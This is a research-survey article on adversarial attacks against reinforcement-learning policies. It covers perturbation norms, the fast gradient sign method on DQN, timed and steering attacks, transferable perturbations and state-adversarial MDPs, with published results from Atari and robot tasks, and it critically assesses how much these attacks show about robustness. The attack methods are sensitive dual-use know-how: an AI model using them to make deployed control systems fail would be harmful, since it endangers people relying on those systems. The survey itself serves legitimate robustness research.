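# Adversarial attacks on reinforcement-learning policies and their limits as a test of robustness

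## Learned policies and what it means to attack one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The program learns a policy, a rule that maps its observations to actions and is now usually a neural network. Such policies play Go and video games at a superhuman level, and some control robots. An adversarial attack on a policy is a disturbance chosen to make it perform badly. The attacker might alter a camera image, introduce an opponent that plays unusually, or tamper with the training. Since 2017 researchers have published many attacks that cause otherwise high-scoring policies to fail. They disagree about how much one can infer from these results about ordinary operation, where disturbances occur but nobody chooses them.

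### A policy that plays Pong

Much of the early work used Atari games, and Pong is the simplest of them. Each player slides a paddle up and down and scores a point when the other misses the ball, and the first to 21 wins. The agent is the program that chooses one player's moves, and its environment is an emulator running the game. The emulator's memory holds the state, meaning everything that determines what happens next, such as the ball's position and speed. The agent sees only the picture on the screen, which is called its observation.

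A single frame does not show which way a ball is moving, so Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave their network the last four frames together. As the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, the combined frames show movement. They also shrank each frame from 210 by 160 pixels in colour to 84 by 84 in grey. One observation is therefore a list of 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 brightness values, which can be scaled to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

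At each step the agent picks an action (a joystick move) and receives a reward, here the change in the score: 1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost, and 0 the rest of the time. Mnih and colleagues warn that feedback on an action may arrive thousands of steps after it. What the agent should maximise is therefore the return, the total reward from now until the game ends at step $T$:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

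The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Test results usually omit the discount. Without it, the return in Pong is the final score margin, which ranges from −21 to 21.

Two functions describe how good a situation is under a policy $\pi$. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. The Pong player has only its four frames, so in practice these stand in for $s$. The Q-values of "up" and "down" are far apart when the ball is about to pass the paddle and almost equal when it is heading for the other side. This gap matters to an attacker who can interfere only occasionally and must choose when to do so.

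Two training methods come up often. Mnih and colleagues introduced DQN (deep Q-network), which trains a network to predict the Q-value of every action by pushing each prediction towards the reward received plus the discounted best prediction for the next step. In a game with six actions, the network outputs six numbers and the policy takes the action with the largest (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which alternates between playing with the current policy and raising the probability of moves that turned out better than expected. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any move's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20 per cent, in one update.

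### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

The idea of attacking a network through its input comes from image classification. Researchers found that they could change the pixels of a correctly labelled photograph so slightly that a person saw no difference, but the classifier gave it a different label. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, prefer a broader definition, which covers any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, however different it looks from an ordinary one. Most of the literature uses the narrower definition, which requires a way to measure how much an input has changed.

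That measure is a norm, a single number for the size of the whole change. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one pixel. The $L_2$ norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The $L_1$ norm is the sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs. The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest change the adversary may make, as measured by the chosen norm.

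The three norms permit very different attacks. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) makes them comparable by setting the limit under each norm to the size of a change of $\epsilon$ to every pixel. For example, the Pong observation contains 28,224 numbers. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the $L_\infty$ limit means that no pixel may change by more than 0.001. The $L_2$ limit is $0.001 \times \sqrt{28{,}224} = 0.168$. The $L_1$ limit is $0.001 \times 28{,}224 \approx 28$, and an adversary may use all of it to turn 28 pixels from black to white.

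Huang and colleagues attacked a DQN policy for Pong with the fast gradient sign method, which uses the network's gradients to find a harmful change with little computation. Their $L_\infty$ perturbation made the policy miss the ball, even though it was small enough to vanish when they converted the picture to ordinary 8-bit format, where neighbouring shades differ by about 0.004. Their $L_1$ perturbation drew a fake ball below the real one. A person would notice the fake ball but could not see the $L_\infty$ perturbation, so "small" in a paper's abstract means little until one knows the norm.

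### Five questions about the adversary

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about an adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argues that without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to falsify or trivially false. For policies, it helps to split capabilities further into what the adversary changes, by how much and when.

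What the adversary changes matters most, because a policy offers more points of entry than a classifier does. In Pong they would look like this:

| What the adversary changes | What happens in Pong |
|---|---|
| Observation | The adversary edits the frames on their way to the network; the real ball moves as before |
| Action | The network puts out "up" and the emulator receives "down" |
| Dynamics | The ball or the paddle moves at a different speed from the one in training |
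| Another agent | The opponent moves its paddle, legally, in a way that confuses the victim |
| Training data | The adversary falsifies the score or the frames while the policy is still learning |

Attacks on observations are among the most heavily studied, according to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The formal version of this setting is the state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP. Papers disagree about whether real attackers could carry out these attacks. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the set-up common and easily satisfied in the real world, because an attacker can typically get state information and watch the victim's actions and rewards. But this only shows that an attacker can read the observations, and the attack has to overwrite them. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave,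 Dennis and colleagues, 2019) assumes that an attacker usually cannot modify another agent's observations directly, so it attacks through an opponent's behaviour instead. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) likewise objects that norm-bounded observation attacks need real-time access to the agent, and substitutes a fixed change to the surroundings.

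Attacks also differ in what the adversary knows. In a white-box attack it has the victim's network weights, while in a black-box attack it does not, though it may still know a lot about how the victim was trained. Huang and colleagues tested one adversary that knew everything about the training except the random starting weights, and a weaker one that did not know the training algorithm either. Such adversaries train a substitute policy on the same task and attack that, hoping the perturbation also works on the victim. It was not obvious beforehand that it would, because a policy gathers its own training data as it plays, so two policies for the same game may end up quite different. For testing a defence, Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming the adversary has full knowledge, following the principle from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

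Norms measure the size of a change to an image well enough, but they fit the other rows of the table badly. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) points out that a bound on how far an attack shifts the next state is hard to check, because most simulators cannot go back and replay the step without the attack. Researchers often bound the adversary's own action instead, so attacks on different parts of the environment are hard to compare. Gilmer and colleagues would, in many cases, drop the requirement that the change be small. For example, someone re-broadcasting a pay-per-view boxing match needs to get past an automatic filter, but the viewers will tolerate obvious cropping.

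Attacks also differ in timing. An adversary may act at every step, only at moments it chooses, once at the start of an episode (by changing a friction coefficient, for instance), or only during training.

Finally, attacks differ in the adversary's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if it changes what the victim does, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the victim does a particular thing the adversary chose. Schott and colleagues distinguish both from attacks that directly aim to minimize the victim's return. The distinction matters because an adversary can change many of the Pong player's moves without making it lose a point.

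### Why a policy is a different kind of target

A policy's output changes its next input, so an attack on one step can affect later ones. A classifier handles each image separately, so making it mislabel one photograph doesn't change the next. Suppose the adversary edits the frames for one step of Pong and the player moves up when it should have moved down. If the ball is at the far end, the player has time to come back and the return is unaffected, but if the ball is almost at the paddle, the player loses the point. In other tasks, a wrong move can take the agent into a situation its training never covered, where it makes more mistakes without further attack. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this compounding along the trajectory as what distinguishes reinforcement learning from supervised learning.

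How an attack affects later steps depends on its row in the table. Schott and colleagues note that a false observation affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the decision at that step. Altered dynamics change the next state directly, whatever the policy decides, and therefore affect everything after it. Wu and colleagues add that the damage may take several steps to appear, which makes an attack harder to evaluate.

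Unlike photographs, which have correct labels, Pong also has no list of correct moves, so Huang and colleagues had to treat the policy's own top choice as correct when they computed their perturbations. Counting changed moves is therefore a poor measure of harm. The better test is to play whole episodes and compare the return under attack with the nominal return, which the victim gets when nobody interferes.

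### Two reasons to attack a policy

Some researchers attack a policy because they expect somebody else to. The adversary in their threat model represents a real person, so it is fair to ask whether that person has the access, the skill and a motive. Gilmer and colleagues asked this about work on defences against small perturbations and concluded that researchers had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" with no specific security concern behind them.

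Others use the adversary as a search procedure to find out how badly a system can fail, with no real attacker in mind. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of catching a failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish that system from one that never fails. An adversary that searches for the failure might find it quickly. If a powerful adversary finds nothing, they argue, that is strong evidence that no unforeseen randomness will cause the failure either. Gilmer and colleagues' complaint does not apply to this second use, because they explicitly set aside work with motives other than security.

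The second use is nevertheless disputed. A policy that resists attack has been shown to withstand only the kinds of disturbance the adversary was allowed to try. Tilting the Pong screen by three degrees changes many pixels by far more than 0.001, so a policy could resist every attack within that budget and still fail on the tilted screen. Carlini and colleagues accept that resistance to norm-bounded attacks does not imply resistance to more realistic ones, but they hold that failure against the former "almost certainly" implies failure against the latter. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, is more sceptical, having found that policies trained to withstand norm-bounded attacks were often more fragile than ordinary ones under changes such as brightness and rotation. A successful attack is also limited as evidence, because it proves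 that a harmful input exists but gives no estimate of how often one will occur when nobody is looking for it.

### Scoring the damage

Atari games have wildly different score ranges, so a drop of 40 points is total collapse in Pong and hardly noticeable in a game that pays out thousands. Korkmaz puts the games on one scale with a normalised impact score:

$$I = \frac{C - A}{C - M}$$

$C$ is the victim's clean score (its score without interference), $A$ is its score under attack, and $M$ is the minimum score the game allows. An impact of 0 means the attack did no harm, and 1 means the victim did as badly as possible.

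In Pong, Korkmaz's version of a well-known image attack, which looks for the smallest change that alters the top-ranked action, reduced a DQN-type policy's average score to −20.8. With a clean score of 21 and a minimum of −21, the impact is (21 + 20.8) / (21 + 21) = 41.8 / 42 = 0.995, as Korkmaz reports. The same attack on the game James Bond had an impact of only 0.451, and this estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 0.231 over ten runs.

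How severe an attack appears depends on the return chosen as the floor. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) normalises returns so that a random policy scores 0 and an ordinarily trained one scores 1. An attack that reduces the victim to random play gives it a score of 0 on this scale, but the attack's impact is below 1 in any game where random moves earn something.

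A policy with a lower impact score is also not necessarily better. Suppose that, in a game with a minimum score of 0, an attack reduces one policy's score from 500 points to 250 and another's from 200 to 150. Their impacts are 0.5 and 0.25, but the first policy still scores 100 points more under attack, so the raw returns belong next to the impact score. Neither the impact score nor the raw returns give the worst-case return, which is the return under the most harmful adversary that the threat model allows. The return under any particular attack is only an upper bound on the worst case, because a stronger attack may reduce the return further.

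## Small changes to what the policy sees

An adversary who attacks a policy through its observations must work out which pixels to brighten and which to darken. The standard technique is the fast gradient sign method, which comes from work on image classifiers.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from a linear function, $g(x) = w^\top x$, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the adversary adds $\eta_i$ to input $i$, the output changes by $\sum_i w_i \eta_i$. Suppose no single change may exceed $\epsilon$. Then the adversary can settle each input separately, adding $\epsilon$ where the weight is positive and subtracting it where the weight is negative:

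$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w), \qquad w^\top \eta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon m n$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. The limit on each input stays the same however large the image is, but the change in the output grows in proportion to $n$.

Although a policy network is nonlinear, its gradient gives a linear approximation near any given input. The gradient lists how fast an output changes as each pixel changes. The adversary chooses a loss $J$ that rises as the network's output moves away from its current action, computes the gradient $\nabla_x J$, and uses it in place of $w$. The method is fast because it takes one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses.

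Huang and colleagues worked out the best perturbation of the linearised loss under each of the three norms, with the limits scaled to match as described earlier:

$$\eta = \begin{cases} \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J) & (L_\infty) \\[4pt] \epsilon\sqrt{d}\;\dfrac{\nabla_x J}{\lVert \nabla_x J\rVert_2} & (L_2) \\[8pt] \text{push the most sensitive pixels to black or white, up to a total of } \epsilon d & (L_1) \end{cases}$$

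where $d$ is the number of inputs. The $L_\infty$ version changes every pixel by the same amount. The $L_2$ version changes sensitive pixels more, and the $L_1$ version spends everything on a few. In a linear model the $L_1$ adversary does at least as much damage as the $L_2$ adversary, which does at least as much as the $L_\infty$ one, provided that the pixels have room to move.

### Why Q-values need a softmax

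The gradient-based attack fails on a DQN without modification. A DQN takes the action with the largest Q-value, so its policy puts probability 1 on that action and 0 on the rest. A slight change to the pixels almost never changes those probabilities, so the gradient is almost always zero and the adversary can't use it to choose how to change the pixels.

Huang and colleagues therefore passed the Q-values through a softmax, which turns them into probabilities that vary smoothly, and defined the loss from the probability of the current top action $a^*$:

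$$p(a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}, \qquad J = -\log p(a^*)$$

The attack uses the softmax only to compute the perturbation. The victim still picks the action with the largest Q-value when it plays. With two actions, "up" and "down", the loss depends only on the gap between their Q-values, and the adversary raises the loss by shrinking the gap.

The Pong observation has 28,224 inputs. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the Q-value of "up" is 0.2 higher than that of "down", and that turning any one pixel from black to white would move this gap by 0.01 in one direction or the other. Changing one pixel by 0.001 of that range moves the gap by only 0.00001. But if the adversary changes every pixel by that amount, each in the direction that shrinks the gap, the gap shrinks by $0.001 \times 0.01 \times 28{,}224 \approx 0.282$. It goes from 0.2 to −0.082, and the paddle moves down.

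If the signs were random, the changes would mostly cancel, and the typical shift would be $0.00001 \times \sqrt{28{,}224} \approx 0.0017$, less than 1 per cent of the gap. In this example, the crafted perturbation produces a shift 168 times as large as is typical for random noise of the same size.

Later evidence has weakened Goodfellow and colleagues' conclusion that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and if the conclusion were right, an input and its attacked version should lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie on different pieces, and that the networks were more non-linear in the attack's direction than in a random one. Linearity still explains how thousands of tiny changes can add up, but it doesn't fully explain why real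 networks fail.

### Four games, three training methods

Huang and colleagues produced the founding result for policies by attacking agents trained to play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with DQN, TRPO and A3C. TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) is a forerunner of PPO that limits how far each update can move the policy. A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) trains a policy network alongside an estimate of the state value. For each game and method, they trained five policies from different random starting weights and kept up to three of the best. The adversary perturbed every observation, and each result is the average return over ten rollouts (complete runs of the game).

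All three methods produced vulnerable policies in all four games. In many cases the $L_\infty$ attack with $\epsilon = 0.001$ cut the return by half or more. The $L_1$ attack did the most damage for a given $\epsilon$, which is consistent with the linear calculation. DQN policies were the most vulnerable, especially to the $L_\infty$ attack on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

The evidence that all the training methods fail is stronger than the evidence for how they rank. Ten rollouts is a small sample, and some combinations, such as A3C on Seaquest, had only one policy good enough to test. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also found DQN more vulnerable than A3C in most of their five games, with Pong the exception.

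### What happens when the image is rounded

A change of 0.001 is lost in an ordinary 8-bit image because the format stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel stored as 100 has the value 100/255, or about 0.3922. If the adversary adds 0.001, the value becomes 0.3932, which is about 100.26 on the original scale and rounds back to 100.

No 8-bit screen, camera or video file could carry the perturbation behind the most quoted number in this literature. The adversary has to write it directly into the network's input, after the software has shrunk the frames and converted them to decimals. Someone with that much access could probably also overwrite the policy's chosen action, and would have little need for an adversarial example.

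Time poses a similar difficulty, because the network receives the last four frames together. An adversary that perturbs the whole stack afresh at each step rewrites three frames the agent has already stored. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, object that earlier attacks either altered the agent's memory in this way or were too slow to run during play. They instead computed a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on any frame. With an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.01, about two and a half grey levels, it reduced the performance of three kinds of agent on three Atari games by up to 100 per cent.

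Rounding therefore undermines the 0.001 figure but not this kind of attack in general. Lin and colleagues used a limit of 0.007, nearly two grey levels. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a gradient attack with a limit of one grey level as a baseline on Pong. *WMAttack* (2026) also sets its limit in pixel units, for attacks on agents that use a learned model of their environment. Perturbations of this size could survive in an ordinary image file, though the adversary still needs a way to insert them into the image stream.

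### Random noise and well-chosen moments

Comparing an attack with random noise of similar size shows whether the harm depends on how the disturbance is chosen. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, made this comparison on an A3C policy for Pong that saw frames of 42 by 42 pixels. They drew random noise for each pixel uniformly between 0 and a maximum. Noise with a maximum of 0.02 or less had little effect, while a maximum of 0.05 or more severely degraded play. The fast gradient sign method succeeded at far lower levels, and they used $\epsilon = 0.001$ in their further attack experiments.

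Their noise only adds brightness, so it also lightens the whole picture, on average by half the noise's maximum value. Noise centred on zero would have been a cleaner comparison and probably a weaker attack, because its expected effect on a linear function is zero.

Kos and Song also tested whether the adversary needs to act on every frame. Perturbing only every tenth frame had little effect. But computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the nine frames in between worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. The attack that perturbed the fewest frames acted only when the victim's estimate of the state value was above 1.4, meaning that the player was close to scoring. It used about 120 perturbations per episode and was much more effective than perturbing only every tenth frame, which used about 125.

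Lin and colleagues took up the question of timing in more detail. In an episode of $L$ steps there are $2^L$ possible choices of when to attack, far too many to search. They settled for a rule of thumb based on how strongly the policy prefers its favourite action to its least favourite:

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(s,a) - \min_a \pi(s,a)$$

where $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability of action $a$, or the softmax of the Q-values for a DQN. The adversary attacks only when $c(s)$ reaches a set threshold. It then uses a slower optimisation method to push the victim towards its least favourite action, within the 0.007 limit. In their Pong example, a perturbation at step 25, with the ball far away, had no effect on the reward. At step 84, with the ball close, it switched the action from up to down and the player lost the point.

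A strategically timed attack changes what the policy sees only when the policy strongly prefers one action. "Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents" tested this attack on DQN and A3C policies for Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command. On average, attacking 25 per cent of the steps reduced the return as much as attacking all of them. The attack assumes that a strong preference marks an important moment, which is true of a well-trained Pong player but not necessarily in every case. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning can instead learn when to attack from the returns its attacks produce.

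"Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents" also describes an "enchanting attack", which aims to steer the victim to a particular state. The adversary first trains a model that predicts future frames from a sequence of actions. It then samples 2,000 possible action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted outcomes look most like the target, and samples again around those. Once it has chosen a plan, it perturbs the observation so that the victim takes the plan's first action, then observes the resulting state and plans again.

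This attack succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time in three of the five games when the target was up to about 40 steps away. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the frame predictions were less accurate. Lin and colleagues chose each target by playing random moves from the starting point, so they knew that the victim could reach it. They counted an attack as successful if the final screen was close enough to the target screen. They did not test the harder task of steering an agent into a rare and disastrous state.

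### Attacks that carry over to other policies

All these attacks use the victim's gradients. Huang and colleagues also measured how much weaker an attack becomes when the gradients come from a substitute policy. Perturbations did less harm than a white-box attack when the substitute was trained by the same method from different starting weights, and less still when it was trained by a different method. In most games the transferred perturbations still reduced the return significantly, especially with larger $\epsilon$, and the $L_1$ attack lost almost no strength. In later experiments surveyed by Wu and colleagues, attacks made for DQN also worked on PPO and on A2C, a close relative of A3C. Attacks made for A2C had to be applied more often when used against other methods.

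But transfer depends heavily on the task. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked simulated robot arms whose policies had learned by copying human demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. They used one fixed perturbation per policy, of up to 16 grey levels, and compared it with random noise of the same size. In the hardest task, the arm had to fit a square nut over a rod. A perturbation computed on a diffusion policy, which produces movements by gradually removing noise, cut a plain copying policy's success rate to 4 per cent, against 64 per cent under random noise. A perturbation computed on the plain copying policy had almost no effect on the diffusion policy, which succeeded 93 per cent of the time, against 96 per cent under random noise.

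The random baseline also changes how to read one of their headline figures. They report that transferred attacks reduced success by up to 88 per cent on the easiest task, lifting a cube. That figure comes from one policy, whose success rate fell from 95 to 11 per cent, but random noise alone lowered it to 41 per cent. The other policies mostly lifted the cube as well as before.

### One direction for many states and games

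Kos and Song's reused perturbations suggest that a policy is sensitive to much the same pattern from one frame to the next. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features across MDPs*, tested whether this sensitivity extends across episodes and games (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal name for an environment such as a game). Korkmaz computed the direction in which the smallest change to a single state would flip a DQN-type policy's action, then added a perturbation in that direction to every state of a different episode or a different game. Korkmaz fixed the perturbation's size at a level where random noise had an insignificant effect.

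The table gives the impact score defined earlier, averaged over ten episodes, for an attack method that favours sparse perturbations.

| Game | New direction in every state | One direction from the same game | One direction from another game | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.646 | 0.764 | 0.496 | 0.078 |
| RoadRunner | 0.821 | 0.961 | 0.816 | 0.027 |
| James Bond | 0.098 | 0.612 | 0.910 | 0.038 |
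| Crazy Climber | 0.750 | 0.980 | 0.993 | 0.054 |
| Time Pilot | 0.815 | 0.517 | 0.312 | 0.031 |
| Pong | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.045 |

In five of the six games, reusing one direction across states did at least as much harm as computing a new one for each state. Even directions from other games did far more harm than noise.

The effect is less general than the table suggests, since only some sensitive directions are shared between games. With a second attack method, directions from other games still had impacts of 0.919 in RoadRunner and 0.966 in Pong, but only 0.022 in BankHeist, 0.036 in Crazy Climber and 0.017 in Time Pilot.

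Korkmaz also applied directions from ordinary policies to adversarially trained ones. Within the same game, the impact was 0.397 in RoadRunner, 0.758 in BankHeist and 1.0 in Pong. This is the paper's evidence that policies trained with different algorithms share these directions, though one algorithm is a hardened version of the other.

A linear policy illustrates why one direction might work throughout a game. Suppose the policy scores each action $a$ as $w_a^\top s$. Adding a multiple of $w_b$ to the observation raises the score of action $b$ by the same amount in every state. If $b$ is often a bad move, the return falls. The recorded actions partly fit this explanation. In Crazy Climber, 71 per cent of the changed actions became the same action, but in Time Pilot only 19 per cent did.

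Sharing between games needs another explanation, because each policy has its own weights. Korkmaz proposes that the games contain non-robust features. The idea comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which showed that image datasets contain patterns that help to predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can destroy. Training only for accuracy does not discourage a network from using them. Similarly, a policy trained only for return might learn to rely on faint patterns in the frames that no human player would notice. Some policies do depend on odd parts of the screen. When Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, blacked out one pixel at a time, an ordinary RoadRunner policy was most sensitive to changes in an area that the player cannot enter.

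A newer hypothesis attributes adversarial vulnerability to superposition. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and changing one disturbs others. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built small classifiers in which they could control this overlap. As the arrangement of features in different networks became more alike, the success rate of attacks transferred between them rose from 5 to 98 per cent. They present superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of vulnerability. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) goes further by seriously considering that superposition may be the main cause, though it acknowledges that no explanation is widely accepted.

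The two accounts may be compatible. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained a toy network on 100 features, 70 of them faint, and found that adversarial training made it discard exactly those 70. But Elimadi defined the non-robust features as the faint ones, which a perturbation of fixed size would disrupt most anyway. None of these three papers studied policies. For policies, Korkmaz's results make it unlikely that the weakness is an accident of one training run, but they don't show how much of it comes from the games and how much from the similar networks that learned to play them.

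### A changed action may cost nothing

In the James Bond row of the table, reusing one direction for every state had an impact of 0.612, while computing a new direction for each state had an impact of 0.098, even though the second attack ought to be stronger. Korkmaz traced the difference to the actions each attack caused. The state-by-state attack pushed the agent into a different action each time, which did little harm. The reused direction kept pushing it towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear the obstacles.

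The value functions introduced earlier give the cost of a single change. If the adversary replaces the victim's choice with action $a'$ in state $s$, and the victim then plays on undisturbed, the expected loss of return is

$$V^\pi(s) - Q^\pi(s,a')$$

An attack that changes the policy's action succeeds by a classifier's standards, but it can have little or no effect on the game. Kos and Song checked Pong's six actions and found only three distinct effects: moving up, moving down and doing nothing. An attack that replaces one "up" action with the other counts as changing the action but makes no difference to the game.

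The fast gradient sign method does not account for how much reward the agent loses when its action changes. Its loss measures only how far the network has moved from the action it originally ranked highest, so the replacement may be nearly as good. Lin and colleagues' attack is better because it aims for the action the agent ranks lowest, but it still considers one step at a time. In James Bond, the agent repeated the same moderately bad action until it could no longer clear an obstacle. An adversary that plans only one step ahead would find such a sequence only by luck.

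## Attackers that learn to minimise the return

An adversary that plans ahead chooses each perturbation for its effect on the whole episode, so it may start with a change that does no harm by itself. Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction where it can go ahead, wait or turn left. Going ahead completes the delivery and earns 1. Waiting misses the delivery slot and ends the episode with 0. Turning left earns no immediate reward and takes the robot onto a walkway beside a ledge. There, turning right still completes the delivery and earns 1, but going ahead sends the robot over the edge, for a reward of −9. Without an attack, the robot would go ahead at the junction, and it would turn right if it were on the walkway.

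Suppose also that the adversary can alter the camera image enough to trigger any of these moves. If it considers one change at a time, the most damaging choice is to make the robot wait, which immediately lowers the return by 1. Making the robot turn left does not, on its own, lower the return, because the robot would then turn right and deliver anyway. But if the adversary interferes again on the walkway and makes the robot go ahead, the return falls by 10, to −9.

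In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) call attacks that treat each step separately "myopic". They sort existing myopic attacks into four types and prove that each type can fail to find the strongest adversary.

### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

Defining the strongest adversary requires a formal model of the attack. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines an SA-MDP as $(S, A, B, R, p, \gamma)$. All of these except $B$ make up an ordinary Markov decision process: the states $S$, the actions $A$, the reward $R(s,a,s')$, the probability $p(s'|s,a)$ of moving from state $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$, and the discount factor $\gamma$. The SA-MDP adds $B$, where $B(s)$ is the set of observations that the adversary may show when the true state is $s$. In Pong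 with an $L_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, this set contains every stack of frames in which no pixel differs from the true one by more than $\epsilon$.

The adversary is a function $\nu$ that picks one observation $\nu(s)$ from $B(s)$. The victim then draws its action from $\pi(\cdot\,|\,\nu(s))$, but the environment responds to that action from the true state $s$. The victim's value under attack is therefore

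$$V_\nu(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma V_\nu(s')\right], \qquad a \sim \pi(\cdot\,|\,\nu(s)), \quad s' \sim p(\cdot\,|\,s,a)$$

where $r$ is the reward for the step and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the victim's action $a$ and the next state $s'$.

The false observation appears in only one place, inside the policy.

Now suppose that the victim has finished training, so $\pi$ no longer changes. From the adversary's side, the victim is then just another part of the environment. The adversary's "action" is the observation $\hat s$ that it shows, and the probability that the next state is $s'$ is

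$$\hat p(s'\,|\,s,\hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a\,|\,\hat s)\, p(s'|s,a)$$

This depends only on the current state and on what the adversary shows, which is exactly what an ordinary Markov decision process requires. If the adversary receives $-r$ whenever the victim receives $r$, then maximising its own return is the same as minimising the victim's. Finding the best attack is therefore a reinforcement-learning problem, and any algorithm for training a policy can also train an attacker. The standard theory carries over too. A strongest adversary exists, it need not randomise, and the victim's value against it satisfies

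$$V_*(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma V_*(s')\right], \qquad a \sim \pi(\cdot\,|\,\hat s), \quad s' \sim p(\cdot\,|\,s,a)$$

For the delivery robot, one can solve this backwards (without discounting). On the walkway, the adversary chooses between 1 and −9, so the value there is −9. At the junction, it chooses between 1 for going ahead, 0 for waiting, and 0 + (−9) for turning left, so the value there is also −9 and the best attack starts with the left turn.

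This argument also applies to policies without a neural network. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) computed an exact optimal policy for a small grid with one target and several traps, and stored its choices in a table. An adversary that could shift the agent's observed position by one square made the agent repeatedly walk into a trap. Some of a policy's weakness therefore comes from relying on accurate observations, and a perfectly smooth network would not remove that weakness.

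### Why there may be no best policy

An ordinary Markov decision process has a policy that is at least as good as every other from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove that an SA-MDP may have no such policy among stationary policies, which choose an action from the current observation alone.

Their counterexample has three states, which can be thought of as rooms in a loop. At each step, the agent either stays or moves to the next room. It earns 1 for moving in room 1 and for staying in rooms 2 and 3, and 0 otherwise. The adversary can make the agent observe any room, regardless of which one it is in. With a discount factor of 0.99, earning 1 at every step gives a value of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. The table gives the value of four policies, each against its strongest adversary.

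| Policy | Start in room 1 | Start in room 2 | Start in room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in room 1, stay in rooms 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The policy in the top row earns 100 from every room when there is no adversary. The adversary makes the agent always take the wrong action by showing it room 2 when it is in room 1, and room 1 when it is anywhere else. The coin-tosser ignores what it sees, so the adversary can't affect it.

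No policy is best from all three rooms. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from rooms 2 and 3, as "always stay" does. To do that, it must stay whatever room it sees, because otherwise the adversary would show it the room that makes it move. But a policy that always stays earns 0 from room 1, where the coin-tosser earns 50.

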